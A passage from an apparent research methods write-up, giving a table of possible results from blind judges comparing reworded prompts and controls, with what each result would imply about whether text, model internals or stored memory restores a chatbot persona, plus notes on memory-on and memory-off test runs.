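| Judges identify rewordings but not controls, and H adds to T | The model's internal position helps to predict which texts restore the persona |
| Judges identify rewordings but not controls, and H adds nothing | The text specifies the persona, with no evidence that a region matters |
| Judges identify rewordings and controls equally often | Default style or genre |
| The persona's owner recognises it when unblinded, but blind judges do not | Selective noticing |
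| The persona returns only in the owner's usual account | Stored memory or custom instructions |

Testing the last row requires a few extra runs in the owner's account, with memory on and then off. The answer may also differ between parts of the persona. For example, judges might identify the self-description under all ten rewordings, the tone under seven and the detailed choices under none. That would mean the text restores the same kind of character, but not the one the user remembers.
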